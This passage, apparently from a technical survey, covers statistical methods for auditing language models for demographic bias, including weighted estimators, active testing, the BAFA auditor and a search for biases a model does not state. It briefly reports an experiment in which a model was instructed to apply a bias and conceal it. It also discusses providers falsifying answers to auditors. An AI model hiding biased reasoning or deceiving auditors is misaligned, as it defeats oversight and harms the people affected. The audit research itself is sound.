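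Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models whether the person in each of 4,472 short biographies was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the models' log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse") by about 0.5, a clear bias in the expected direction. But the log-odds varied so widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. For the larger model, swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, a difference of about 31 biographies. Ranking by margin would put the few biographies whose answers such a shift could change first.

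Looking only at flips would miss part of the bias in the same experiment. The bias also affected the scores of biographies far from the boundary, which could matter if an organisation used the scores to rank candidates or changed the decision threshold. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which examines how models simulate different groups' susceptibility to misinformation, likewise warns that low flip rates do not guarantee fairness. A tester with access to probabilities can measure the average signed shift on a random sample of pairs, even if none of them flip.

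Testers can therefore run borderline cases first, provided that they check which group the flips favour. If 40 loan decisions flip in a set with one mutant per original, a model with no consistent bias would split them 30 to 10 or more unevenly only about once in 450 tests. The check can miss biases that favour different groups in different kinds of cases and cancel out overall, so it is worth repeating for each kind of case with enough flips.

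The remedy also depends on whether the flips show bias or instability. If they go in both directions and neutral edits cause just as many, the organisation can send close cases to a person or take a majority vote over several wordings. Such a vote would not remove a consistent shift against one group, so the organisation would have to change the model or stop using it for that decision.

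## Statistical theory for estimating how common bias is from a prioritised sample

The better a ranking works, the more its top pairs overstate how common bias is. For example, 400 of 10,000 pairs, or 4%, might reveal bias. If the top fifth of the list holds 73% of those 400, the recall that Hadj Kacem and colleagues report for FinMA, a tester who runs that fifth finds 292 label changes in 2,000 pairs. This rate of 14.6% is more than three times the true one. The 8,000 untested pairs hold the other 108, a rate of 1.35%.

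The rate among the tested pairs equals the true rate times the recall, divided by the share of pairs tested. With a recall of 0.73 and 20% of pairs tested, the rate is too high by a factor of 0.73 / 0.20 = 3.65. Because recall can differ between models, a ranked test can put two models in the wrong order. With DistilRoBERTa's ranking and a 40% budget, the tested pairs would show a rate of 7% to 9% for FinMA and about 5% for FinGPT, although FinGPT changed its label more often across the whole pool.

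### Weighting results by their chance of selection

The tester can correct the rate by choosing pairs at random, with a higher probability for pairs with higher scores. The chance that pair i ends up in the test is its inclusion probability, π_i. Each result then counts 1/π_i times:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ y_i / π_i.

N is the number of pairs in the pool, y_i is 1 if pair i reveals bias and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over the tested pairs. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced this estimator in 1952. A bias-revealing pair with an inclusion probability of 0.2 counts as five pairs when it is tested, so on average it counts once. The same weights correct other averages, such as gaps between groups.

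Suppose a pool has ten pairs, five with high scores and an inclusion probability of 0.8, and five with low scores and an inclusion probability of 0.2. The tester decides on each pair separately, so runs five on average. One pair in each group reveals bias, which makes the true rate 20%. Only these two pairs affect the estimate:

| Bias-revealing pairs in the test | Probability | Sum of weights | Estimated rate |
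|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.16 | 1.25 + 5 = 6.25 | 62.5% |
| High-scoring one only | 0.64 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| Low-scoring one only | 0.04 | 5 | 50% |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0 | 0% |

Multiplying each estimate by its probability gives 10% + 8% + 2% + 0% = 20%. The estimator is therefore unbiased in the statistical sense, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. But none of the four outcomes is close to 20%, and the most common one is too low. The low-scoring pair causes most of the error, because the tester usually misses it and counts it five times when the sample includes it. Larger samples have the same problem to a lesser degree.

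### What a strict ranking leaves out

A tester who runs only the top of the list gives those pairs an inclusion probability of 1 and all the others 0. Each tested pair then has a weight of 1, and the estimate for the pool of 10,000 is 292 / 10,000 = 2.92%, which is too low. Changing the weights cannot correct this, because the untested pairs have no results to weight.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) showed in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the estimate falls short by exactly the total loss on the inputs that have no chance of selection, divided by N. The loss is whatever the test measures on each input, so for a pair it is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. In the example the shortfall is 108 / 10,000, or 1.08 percentage points, but the tester can't know this without running some of the omitted pairs. From a strict ranked test, the tester can conclude only that the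 true rate lies between 2.92% and 82.92%, the rate if every untested pair revealed bias.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest a simple change to any rule that always takes the top-ranked input. With a small probability, the tester instead picks at random from all the remaining inputs, so each one has some chance of being selected. If that probability is 0.1, about one test in ten is chosen at random.

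### How strongly to favour high scores

Favouring high scores finds more bias-revealing pairs but leaves fewer tests for the rest of the pool, where each result has a large weight. The table compares four ways of spending 2,000 tests on the pool of 10,000. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, in percentage points. The last column assumes that the score is useless, so that the top fifth holds only a fifth of the bias-revealing pairs:

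| Selection | Tests in top fifth | Tests in the rest | Bias-revealing pairs found, good score | Standard error, good score | Standard error, useless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 400 | about 1,600 | 80 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| By square root of flip probability | 900 | 1,100 | 146 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| By flip probability | 1,460 | 540 | 220 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Top of the list only | 2,000 | 0 | 292 | no valid estimate | no valid estimate |

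In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) chose inputs with probability proportional to their expected loss, which for a yes-or-no result is the probability of a failure. A pair in the top fifth is 10.8 times as likely to reveal bias as one in the rest, so this rule draws most of the tests from the top fifth. It finds nearly three times as many bias-revealing pairs as random selection and estimates how common bias is with about the same precision.

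Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, instead use the square root of the expected squared loss, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will fail. For label changes, this is the square root of the flip probability, which makes a pair in the top fifth only 3.3 times as likely to be tested as a pair outside it. With a good score, the estimate is as precise as one from about 2,800 random tests, and the tester still finds almost twice as many bias-revealing pairs as random testing would.

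If the score is unrelated to bias, the estimate is less precise than one from random selection. Under the rule based on flip probability, 2,000 tests are only as precise as about 825 random ones, because four-fifths of the bias-revealing pairs lie outside the top fifth of scores, and each of the few that the tester finds there counts about 15 times in the estimate.

This happened when Kossen and colleagues estimated the average loss of an image classifier by favouring images on which it was uncertain. The result was less accurate than with random selection, and they suspect that the network's uncertainty was unreliable. The best surrogate they tried for this network was a random forest, a simpler kind of model that needs less computation, because its mistakes differed from the network's. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues likewise found that random selection beat standard active testing on two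 sets of images, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly.

Setting a minimum selection probability limits how large the weights can get. Berrada and colleagues raised every probability below a tenth of the uniform value to that level, which caps the weights at about 10.

In ordinary accuracy tests on four neural networks and three datasets, Guerriero and colleagues found that DeepEST estimated accuracy well and generally exposed far more wrong answers than existing sampling methods. Asgari and colleagues found no systematic trade-off between estimating accuracy and exposing wrong answers for statistical sampling strategies.

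### Drawing inputs one at a time

In active testing, the tester draws inputs one after another, never takes the same one twice, and may update the scores along the way. The overall inclusion probability of an input then depends on every possible sequence of draws and is hard to calculate. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which Farquhar and colleagues introduced, needs only the probability used at each draw:

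estimated average loss = (1/M) × Σ v_m × ℓ_m,

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1).

Here M is the number of tests, ℓ_m is the loss on the m-th input drawn, and q_m is the tester's probability of drawing that input from the N − m + 1 that remained. Suppose the tester plans four tests from a pool of ten. At the first draw, random selection gives each input a probability of 0.10 and a weight of 1. An input with a probability of 0.25 has a weight of 1 + (6/9) × (0.4 − 1) = 0.6, and one with a probability of 0.04 has a weight of 1 + (6/9) × (2.5 − 1) = 2.

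If the tester makes only one draw, the weight is 1/(N × q), the ordinary inverse probability. If the tester runs the whole pool, every weight is 1. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) balances early and late draws, which a simpler version of the estimator weighted unequally even when all inputs had the same chance of being drawn.

Kossen and colleagues found that active testing with LURE needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection for the same precision on the easier image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. But the weights depend on the scores at the time of each draw, and later improvements to the scores do not change them. According to *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), badly calibrated early weights can therefore make the final estimate much noisier.

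### Experiments on a 70-billion-parameter model

Berrada and colleagues applied LURE to language models. Their targets were the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the target gave to the correct label. Each surrogate had a small set of labelled examples in its prompt, usually 50, and was not updated afterwards.

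Across four text-classification tasks and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median squared error was 32% lower than with random selection, and the reduction was typically between 25% and 50%. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, random selection would need about 47% more labels to match a 32% reduction. Before squaring, the error is about 18% smaller.

Some of the gains came from targets that did the task badly. Without worked examples, for instance, the 70-billion-parameter model classified only 26% of financial sentences correctly. With them, it was the most accurate target on all five tasks that Berrada and colleagues tried, and the results were mixed. Their figures for 200 labels give these changes in squared error compared with random selection:

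| Task | 7B Llama 2 surrogate | 70B Llama 2 surrogate | 4B Gemma 3 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | −45% | −52% | −47% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | −16% | +126% | 0% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | +20% | −20% | −12% |
| Hate speech | +18% | +5% | −7% |
| General-knowledge questions | +31% | +12% | −7% |

All three surrogates worked well on financial sentiment, the task closest to FinMA's. But the 7-billion-parameter surrogate did worse than random selection on three of the five tasks. On subjective and objective sentences, its scores had almost no correlation with the target's loss. The scores behind this table also use the target's predictions on the whole pool, so they would not reduce the number of calls to the target in a bias test, unlike scores from the surrogate alone.

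Berrada and colleagues traced the large failure on film reviews to wrong labels in the dataset. They inspected 136 reviews whose recorded label had a probability below 5% under the target model, and found that 67% were mislabelled. Removing all 136 solved the problem. The likely mechanism is that the large surrogate's predictions matched the target's on these reviews, so they had a low chance of selection. When one did enter the sample, the wrong label produced a very large loss, which LURE then multiplied by a large weight.

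A tester normally runs a test only once and needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues take the weighted losses from a single run, resample them with replacement 1,000 times, and measure how much the averages vary. Their approximate 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels.

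This resampling treats the results as independent even though each draw affects the next, so it has no theoretical guarantee. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derived confidence intervals for LURE that are valid in large samples, provided every remaining input always has a minimum chance of selection.

### From predictive loss to pairs

To use LURE on pairs of texts, the tester sets the loss to 1 if the model's label changes between the two versions and 0 if it doesn't. This replaces the predictive loss that Berrada and colleagues measured. A high predictive loss is not evidence of bias, because a model can give both versions the same wrong label. The label-change loss requires no human labels, so mislabelled data cannot cause the failure that it can cause when the tester uses predictive loss, and no single loss can exceed 1.

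The tester also needs to convert the surrogate's score, such as a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.03, into a probability that the target's label will change. The tester could run a few hundred random pairs on the target, group them by the size of the surrogate's shift, and use the flip rate in each group to set the selection probabilities for the remaining pool. Errors in these rates make the estimate less precise but not systematically too high or too low, as long as every pair has some chance of selection.

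Rare label changes make the estimate noisier. Every text in the experiments of Berrada and colleagues had some loss, whereas 96 of every 100 pairs in the example have a loss of 0. With so few nonzero losses, the estimate depends on a few label changes, some with large weights, so confidence intervals that assume a normal distribution can be misleading.

The estimate is also less precise when mutants of the same original give similar results. If a tester draws 500 pairs by taking all the mutants of about 68 originals, and results within each original have a correlation of 0.5, the sample is only as informative as about 119 independent pairs. The standard error calculation should therefore treat each original and its mutants as one unit.

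### What a test with no label changes proves

If a share p of the pool reveals bias, the chance of finding none in n random pairs is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n random pairs reveal no bias, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons reporting operations without complications use this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30.

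If a test of 500 random pairs finds no bias, it therefore supports a claim that fewer than 0.6% of the pairs in the pool reveal bias. Testing 3,000 pairs with the same result lowers the limit to 0.1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* states that, in drug safety, the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 100 of the 3,000 pairs mention a disability, the limit for those pairs is 3%.

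When a random sample does contain label changes, the tester can calculate an exact interval for how often they occur. For example, three flips in 500 random pairs give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.1% to 1.7%. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) use this method to bound how often a model's responses are unbiased, drawing random sets of prompts that differ only in a demographic detail. They contrast this with searches for the worst cases, which can show that biased responses exist but not how common they are.

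Finding no label changes in the top 2,000 pairs of a ranking does not limit how many the other 8,000 could contain. Inferring that the rest are also free of label changes assumes that the ranking works for the model under test. FinGPT's bias-revealing pairs were less common at the top of the list than elsewhere, so finding none there could also mean that the ranking had failed.

### Reserving some tests for random pairs

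A tester can keep most of the benefit of a ranking and still estimate the overall rate by running the top k pairs and then r random pairs from the rest. If f of the top pairs reveal bias, and a share q of the random ones does, the estimate is

(f + (N − k) × q) / N.

This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator with an inclusion probability of 1 for the top pairs and r/(N − k) for the others. The top pairs add no sampling error because the tester runs all of them. The standard error is therefore about

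((N − k)/N) × √(q(1 − q)/r),

and slightly less if the random tests cover much of the rest. The table applies this to a budget of 2,000 tests in the pool of 10,000. It assumes that the bias-revealing pairs are evenly spread within the top fifth. This probably overstates the cost of the reserve, since the tester gives up the lowest-ranked pairs first:

| Random tests | Top-ranked tests | Bias-revealing pairs found | Standard error, percentage points |
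|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 292 | no valid estimate |
| 100 | 1,900 | 279 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 266 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 230 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 174 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 80 | 0.39 |

Selecting 200 tests at random instead of by priority finds 26 fewer cases of bias, but makes it possible to estimate the rate. Increasing the number of random tests to 500 misses another 36 cases and reduces the standard error by only 0.2 points. Reserving 10% to 25% of the budget for random tests is therefore reasonable in this example.

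Stored results can make estimates from random tests more precise. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine a sample with predictions for the whole pool that take little compute. On tabular and image data, their method was usually more accurate than both LURE and random selection. A simple version for bias tests starts with the known flip rate of an earlier model version and adds the average difference between the new and old results in a random sample. Suppose both versions flip on 4% of pairs and share 80% of those flips. The two results then differ on only 1.6% of pairs, and 500 random tests give as precise an estimate as 1,200 would without the old results. DistilRoBERTa's label changes would help much less in estimating FinMA's flip rate, because the two models rarely changed their labels on the same pairs.

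The random tests also give a rough estimate of how much the ranking has missed. Suppose a tester runs all 2,000 top pairs and then 200 random pairs from the rest, and three of the 200 reveal bias. The estimated recall is 71%, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 92%. If the tester instead runs 1,000 random pairs and 13 reveal bias, the estimate is 74% and the interval narrows to between 62% and 84%.

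Lawyers face the same problem when software ranks documents for a court case and they must decide when to stop reading. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that a common stopping rule is invalid. Under this rule, reviewers estimate recall after each batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target, so they tend to stop when the estimate is too high by chance. In an example with a target of 50% and a random sample of ten relevant documents, the average recall at the stopping point is about 45%.

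Repeated checks also make the rule of three unreliable. If 3% of the untested pairs reveal bias, a random batch of 100 will contain none of them about 5% of the time. A tester who draws up to ten batches and stops at the first clean one has a 39% chance of finding a clean batch. The tester should therefore fix the number of random tests in advance and include all of them in the estimate.

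## Simulated audits that choose each query from earlier answers

Most of the methods described so far rank the inputs before the test begins. In an adaptive audit, the tester uses earlier answers to choose the next inputs. Researchers have simulated such audits to measure a gap between groups and to decide which of many suspected biases deserve further testing.

### Narrowing the range of possible gaps

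In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) introduced the idea behind the first kind of audit. Their auditor knows what type of model the company uses and estimates the gap in its approval rates between two groups. After each answer, the auditor rules out every model of that type that would have answered differently. The true gap must lie between the smallest and largest gaps among the remaining models. Once those two gaps differ by at most 2ε, the auditor reports their midpoint, which is wrong by at most ε.

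Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone who earns more than some cut-off. The lender has rejected an applicant who earns $40,000 and approved one who earns $50,000. A query about someone who earns $80,000 would be useless, because every remaining cut-off would approve them. A query about $45,000 would halve the remaining range. If every cut-off between $40,000 and $50,000 produces a gap of 5 to 15 percentage points, the auditor can already report 10 points and be wrong by at most 5.

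For a set V of models that fit the answers so far, the number of further queries that the best fixed strategy needs in the worst case is

Cost(V) = 0 if the gaps in V differ by at most 2ε, and otherwise 1 + min_x max_y Cost(V_xy).

V_xy is the set that remains after the target gives answer y to input x. The auditor picks the input that leaves the least work if the target gives the less helpful answer. Yan and Zhang proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient program can closely approximate how much work remains. They therefore designed a faster method, which repeatedly searches for two models that fit a set of answers, one with the largest gap and one with the smallest.

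The reduction in queries depends on how flexible the company's model can be. Random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so an error of 0.02 requires some multiple of 2,500 queries. For a linear classifier with d features that follow a normal distribution within each group, a number roughly proportional to d is enough. But Yan and Zhang proved that for sufficiently flexible types of model, no method does much better than random sampling in the worst case. Language models are extremely flexible, so any reduction has to come from regularities in their behaviour that an auditor can't take for granted.

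### How BAFA works

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to language models in *Audit Me If You Can*, with a program called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor). It estimates how much more accurately a model ranks texts about one group than texts about another. It measures accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

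For example, a toxicity model might give two toxic comments about one group scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.2. Each toxic comment scores higher than each harmless one, so the AUC is 1. If the scores for another group are 0.8 and 0.4 for toxic comments and 0.6 and 0.1 for harmless ones, the toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75 and the gap between the two groups' AUCs is 0.25.

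To calculate this gap, the auditor needs each text's true label and the group it concerns, which a test on original-mutant pairs doesn't require. The AUC gap can also miss bias that a pair test would find. If the model added 0.1 to every score in the second group, that group's AUC would still be 0.75, but a site that removes comments scoring above 0.65 would now delete a harmless one.

A BAFA audit has four steps:

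1. The auditor queries the target on a seed set, with one text for each combination of group and true label.
2. BAFA trains two small surrogate models to match the target's scores on the queried texts to within 0.01. It trains one to make the AUC gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. The two gaps form an interval. If half its width is within the chosen tolerance, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint.
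4. Otherwise, BAFA compares the surrogates' scores on up to 1,000 unqueried texts. The auditor queries the 16 on which they disagree most and returns to step 2.

If the surrogates score a comment 0.9 and 0.3, the target's answer must contradict at least one of them, whereas it may fit both if the scores are 0.51 and 0.50. BAFA also favours combinations of group and label that are scarce among the queried texts, which is a rougher correction than weighting each result by its chance of selection.

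### Results on comments and biographies

Hartmann and colleagues used BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, as the surrogate in two simulated audits. The first target was HateBERT, a version of BERT for detecting hate speech. They trained it on deliberately mislabelled data to create an AUC gap of about 0.14 between comments about white and Black people. They audited it on about 50,000 comments.

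The second target was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It had scored 50,000 biographies by how likely each person was to be a professor, and the AUC gap between men and women was about 0.02 to 0.045. Hartmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times and recorded how many queries it took for the average error to fall below a tolerance of 0.02 or 0.05:

| Method | Comments, 0.02 | Comments, 0.05 | Biographies, 0.02 | Biographies, 0.05 |
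|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| BAFA's estimate with stratified queries | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |
| Sampling that favours scores near 0.5 | 8,436 | 932 | 5,396 | 356 |

Stratified sampling draws texts at random from each group in proportion to its size and calculates the gap directly from their scores. At the stricter tolerance, BAFA needed about a fortieth as many queries as stratified sampling on comments and a fifth as many on biographies.

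Most of this saving came from using the midpoint of BAFA's interval as the estimate, rather than from choosing the queries. The second row of the table combines this estimate with stratified sampling. On comments, the change of estimate alone reduced the number of queries by a factor of 13, and active selection reduced it by a further factor of 3. On biographies, the factors were 3.4 and 1.5. An auditor could therefore get much of the benefit from a random sample and a surrogate.

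### Where BAFA gained little

On biographies, BAFA did worse than the simpler methods for the first 100 to 120 queries, and its lead over stratified sampling was modest by 1,000. These were the average errors:

| Method | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 0.098 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Stratified sampling | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.025 |
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

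Bayesian optimisation here chooses texts by their embeddings, using a statistical model to estimate which ones are likely to be informative. It needs no interval and ended with a lower error than BAFA.

BAFA's error fell slowly after 250 queries, so the reported saving in queries depends heavily on the exact error tolerance. Its error took 340 queries to fall below 0.02, but could have taken up to 1,000 to reach 0.018. The baseline figures are uncertain too. For stratified sampling on comments, the 95% interval around 5,956 queries runs from 1,268 to 7,652.

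At the looser tolerance of 0.05, BAFA needed 148 queries on biographies and stratified sampling needed 212, a small reduction. That tolerance is also too loose to be informative here, because the true gap was at most 0.045 and an auditor could have met it by reporting no gap without making any queries. Even the stricter tolerance of 0.02 is close to the size of the gap. If the true gap is 0.02, any estimate between 0 and 0.04 counts as accurate, which is not enough to establish that a gap exists.

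### Why the interval is not a guarantee

In theory, an auditor can use the interval to decide when to stop. Hartmann and colleagues did not use this rule in their experiments. They calculated the query counts by comparing the estimates with the true gap, which they already knew but an auditor of a new model would not.

The stopping rule might not have worked well. In a comparison of settings, BAFA's final interval averaged 0.183 in width with the amount of surrogate training used for comments. Half of that is 0.09, more than four times the stricter tolerance, so many auditors would have continued until their budget ran out. The width also depends on how long BAFA trains the surrogates. In a variant that combines disagreement with Bayesian optimisation, the final width averaged 0.009 after eight rounds of training and 0.139 after ten. A narrow interval can therefore mean that the training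 failed to find the most extreme models that fit the answers.

BAFA's interval contained the true gap in 95.4% of rounds on comments, where the surrogate and the target belong to the same model family, but in only 33.3% on biographies, where they differ greatly. The true gap lay outside the interval by an average of 0.0095, which is between a fifth and a half of the gap itself. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the two models differ in design. A separate random sample would be a safer check.

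### What the extra computation costs

BAFA replaces calls to the target with computation on the auditor's own hardware. The 196 experimental runs took 828 hours of GPU time, an average of 4.2 hours each. Each query took 17 to 40 seconds, depending on the dataset and variant, and most of that time was spent training the two surrogates.

On biographies, BAFA needed 1,408 fewer queries than stratified sampling to reach the stricter tolerance. At 17 seconds per query, its 340 queries take about 1.6 hours of processor time, or $3.20 if the auditor rents a processor at $2 an hour. It would save about $2.50 on calls at the label-only rate calculated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, or $59 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call. So BAFA would lose money on short answers but more than cover its cost on long ones. If each query were an agent run costing $1.84, the average for the agents discussed earlier,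 BAFA would save about $2,600.

This comparison assumes that the true labels already exist. BAFA chooses its queries using labels for the whole pool, while random sampling needs labels only for the sampled texts. If people have to label 50,000 biographies first, labelling them would cost more than any saving on calls.

### Companies that change their model or their answers

A company could change its model after an audit but keep its answers to the audited queries. Yan and Zhang describe an auditor who has checked a random half of one group's applications and estimated the gap accurately. If the company can decide the other applications however it likes, it can still move the gap by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate holds for every model that fits the recorded answers, and show that such an audit can take far more queries than estimating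 the gap once.

A company can also give false answers during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses this weakness in audits that rely on queries alone, and *Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers it for an auditor with a fixed number of queries. BAFA has no defence against false answers, since its surrogates must match whatever scores the company returns.

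Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose that the auditor submit one person from each group at a time and that the company reveal only the difference between its decisions, which makes the model harder to copy. If the company may be falsifying answers, the auditor replaces each query with several similar ones and takes the most common answer.

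The number of repetitions can be very large. It is

R = 2/(1 − 2β)² × ln(2N/δ), rounded up.

The number of repetitions each query needs rises with β, the probability that an answer is misleading, either because the company falsified it or because the similar person would honestly get a different decision. If an audit of an honest company would need N = 100 queries and the accepted chance of failure is δ = 0.05, the auditor needs 26 repetitions per query when β is 0.1 and 415 when it is 0.4. At β = 0.4, the audit would take 41,500 queries instead of 100, which would cancel any reduction from choosing them well.

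Ajarra and Basu also explain when active selection helps, a question Yan and Zhang had left open. It depends on how many separate places a difference in treatment could occur. If a model can treat the groups equally on every query except one, and that one could be any of an unlimited number, choosing queries actively has no general advantage over random sampling. Their experiments used small classifiers on tables of criminal, credit and school records, not language models.

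### Dropping unpromising bias hypotheses

BAFA requires the auditor to decide in advance which groups to compare. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) instead use a program that proposes possible biases and spends more model calls on the promising ones. They look for factors that change a model's decisions but that the model does not give as a reason in its written reasoning. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair.

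The program first groups the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 texts, but none of the target's answers, and suggests factors that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. For each factor, another model writes two versions of an input, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A quality check rejected 42% of the proposed factors left after removing duplicates, because their versions also differed in other ways.

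The target then decides on both versions of about 200 inputs, and the sample grows at each later stage. The program compares the two directions of change with McNemar's test. If a pairs change in favour of the factor and b against it, the test statistic is

z = (a − b) / √(a + b).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions change, 70 in favour of the factor and 30 against it. Then z is 40/10 = 4, and the effect is 4 percentage points. Changes caused by random instability would tend to split 50 to 50, which gives a z of 0. A consistent reaction to some other difference in wording would still count as bias, which is why the quality check matters.

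Testing many factors makes false alarms more likely, so the program divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of factors. With 80 factors, z must exceed 3.4 at the end of the test. The test can stop early with a positive result only if z exceeds 6.8 after a quarter of the inputs or 4.8 after half. These thresholds are hard to reach. If 10% of decisions change, the first 250 pairs contain 25 changes, and z would be only 5 even if all 25 went the same way.

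The program also drops a factor if, on the current trend, it has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance by the end. This rule applies only after 25 decisions have changed, so that a factor that rarely matters is not dropped after a few pairs with unchanged decisions. The program also drops factors that the target states as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant answers.

For GPT-4.1 in the hiring task, the program started with 90 factors. It dropped 59 because the model openly cited them and 24 because they were unlikely to reach significance. Of the remaining seven, six counted as unstated biases and one reached the end without a significant result.

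### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. They found 52 unstated biases in three tasks:

| Task | Inputs | Factors tested | Biases found | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 90 | 23 | Five models favoured women, and five favoured Black applicants |
| Loans | 2,500 | 152 | 18 | Five models favoured women, and three favoured fluent English |
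| University admissions | 1,500 | 79 | 11 | Four models favoured minority applicants, and three favoured women |

The total counts each combination of model and factor separately, so several ways of signalling gender to one model can count as several biases. All the gender effects favoured women and all the racial ones favoured minorities. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a janitor with an income of $156,564. It rejected the loan on suspicion of fraud when the applicant was described as Caucasian, but called the income strong and approved the loan when he was described as African American. The search also found that Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a job that did not require Spanish, a factor that earlier work on the same résumés had not covered.

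The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. The strict thresholds make these estimates too large on average, because a weak effect passes only when chance exaggerates it. Arcuschin and colleagues call the effects lower bounds because the thresholds exclude borderline results, but that exclusion means only that the program probably missed some biases. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of which change, the program has about an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 4.6 points.

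Arcuschin and colleagues tested the program by instructing a model to apply a bias and conceal it. The program found 34 of 40 such biases. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified the factor as one the model had mentioned.

That filter is a serious drawback for a tester who wants to find all bias. In a follow-up test, good English raised the acceptance rate in hiring by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 reported effects, but the program excluded it because the model usually cited it. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in admissions, yet it sometimes gave an applicant's background as a reason to admit them. For a general bias test, the tester should turn the filter off, though this would leave more factors to test and raise the cost.

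### How much early stopping saved

Early stopping reduced the number of pairs per factor by about 40%. The whole study cost $5,043, about a third less than the estimated $7,500 without early stopping. The saving was less than 40% because a quarter of the money went on writing the altered inputs. The cost per reported bias was $97.

The program needs only four to six rounds of queries, so Arcuschin and colleagues could query GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 in half-price batches. BAFA needed about nine rounds on comments and 21 on biographies, with 16 queries per round, and each round can start only after the surrogates finish training.

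### Measuring one gap or searching for many

BAFA selects texts whose scores would narrow the range of possible values for a single gap, whether or not the target treats anyone unfairly on them. Its queries are therefore a poor source of biased cases to study or repair. Arcuschin and colleagues' program is better suited to that purpose because each changed decision comes with a matched pair of texts. But it selects factors, not texts, and even when a factor matters, many of the pairs it runs reveal nothing.

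A tester with existing original-mutant pairs could use the same stopping rules without a surrogate. Suppose there are 20 kinds of substitution, with 1,000 pairs each. If the tester drops 15 kinds after 250 pairs each and finishes the other five, the test takes 8,750 pairs instead of 20,000. The tester should run the pairs within each kind in random order. A ranked order would inflate the early results, and the rules would then keep too many kinds.

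## Evidence on the failures that prioritisation misses

A ranked test can find most of the bias in a pool and still leave many biased cases untested. If 4% of the 125,161 pairs in the experiment by Hadj Kacem and colleagues reveal bias, the pool contains about 5,000 such pairs. A ranking with a recall of 73% places about 3,650 of them in the first fifth of the list and about 1,350 in the rest.

Those 1,350 pairs rank low because the surrogate's probabilities barely changed, yet the target changes its label on them. A repair based on the failures found by a random test may well fix many of the missed ones, because the two groups resemble each other. This is less likely after a ranked test, because the missed failures can share a cause that hardly appears among those found.

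Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 biased pairs concern disability, and that the ranking finds 10% of these and 80% of the other 4,500. Overall recall is still 73%. Disability pairs make up 10% of all biased pairs, but 1.4% of those found and a third of those missed.

### Bias that appears only when two attributes change

A tester who checks only single changes never finds hidden bias. A tester who uses single-change labels to decide which double changes to run first will find it last, because neither single change altered the label. Souani and colleagues found that 16.62% of the double changes that revealed bias were hidden, but the share varied widely between models. The table combines their figures with those for the financial models:

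| Model | Double changes that reveal bias | Hidden share of these | Hidden cases per 1,000 double changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.26% | 18.19% | 31 |
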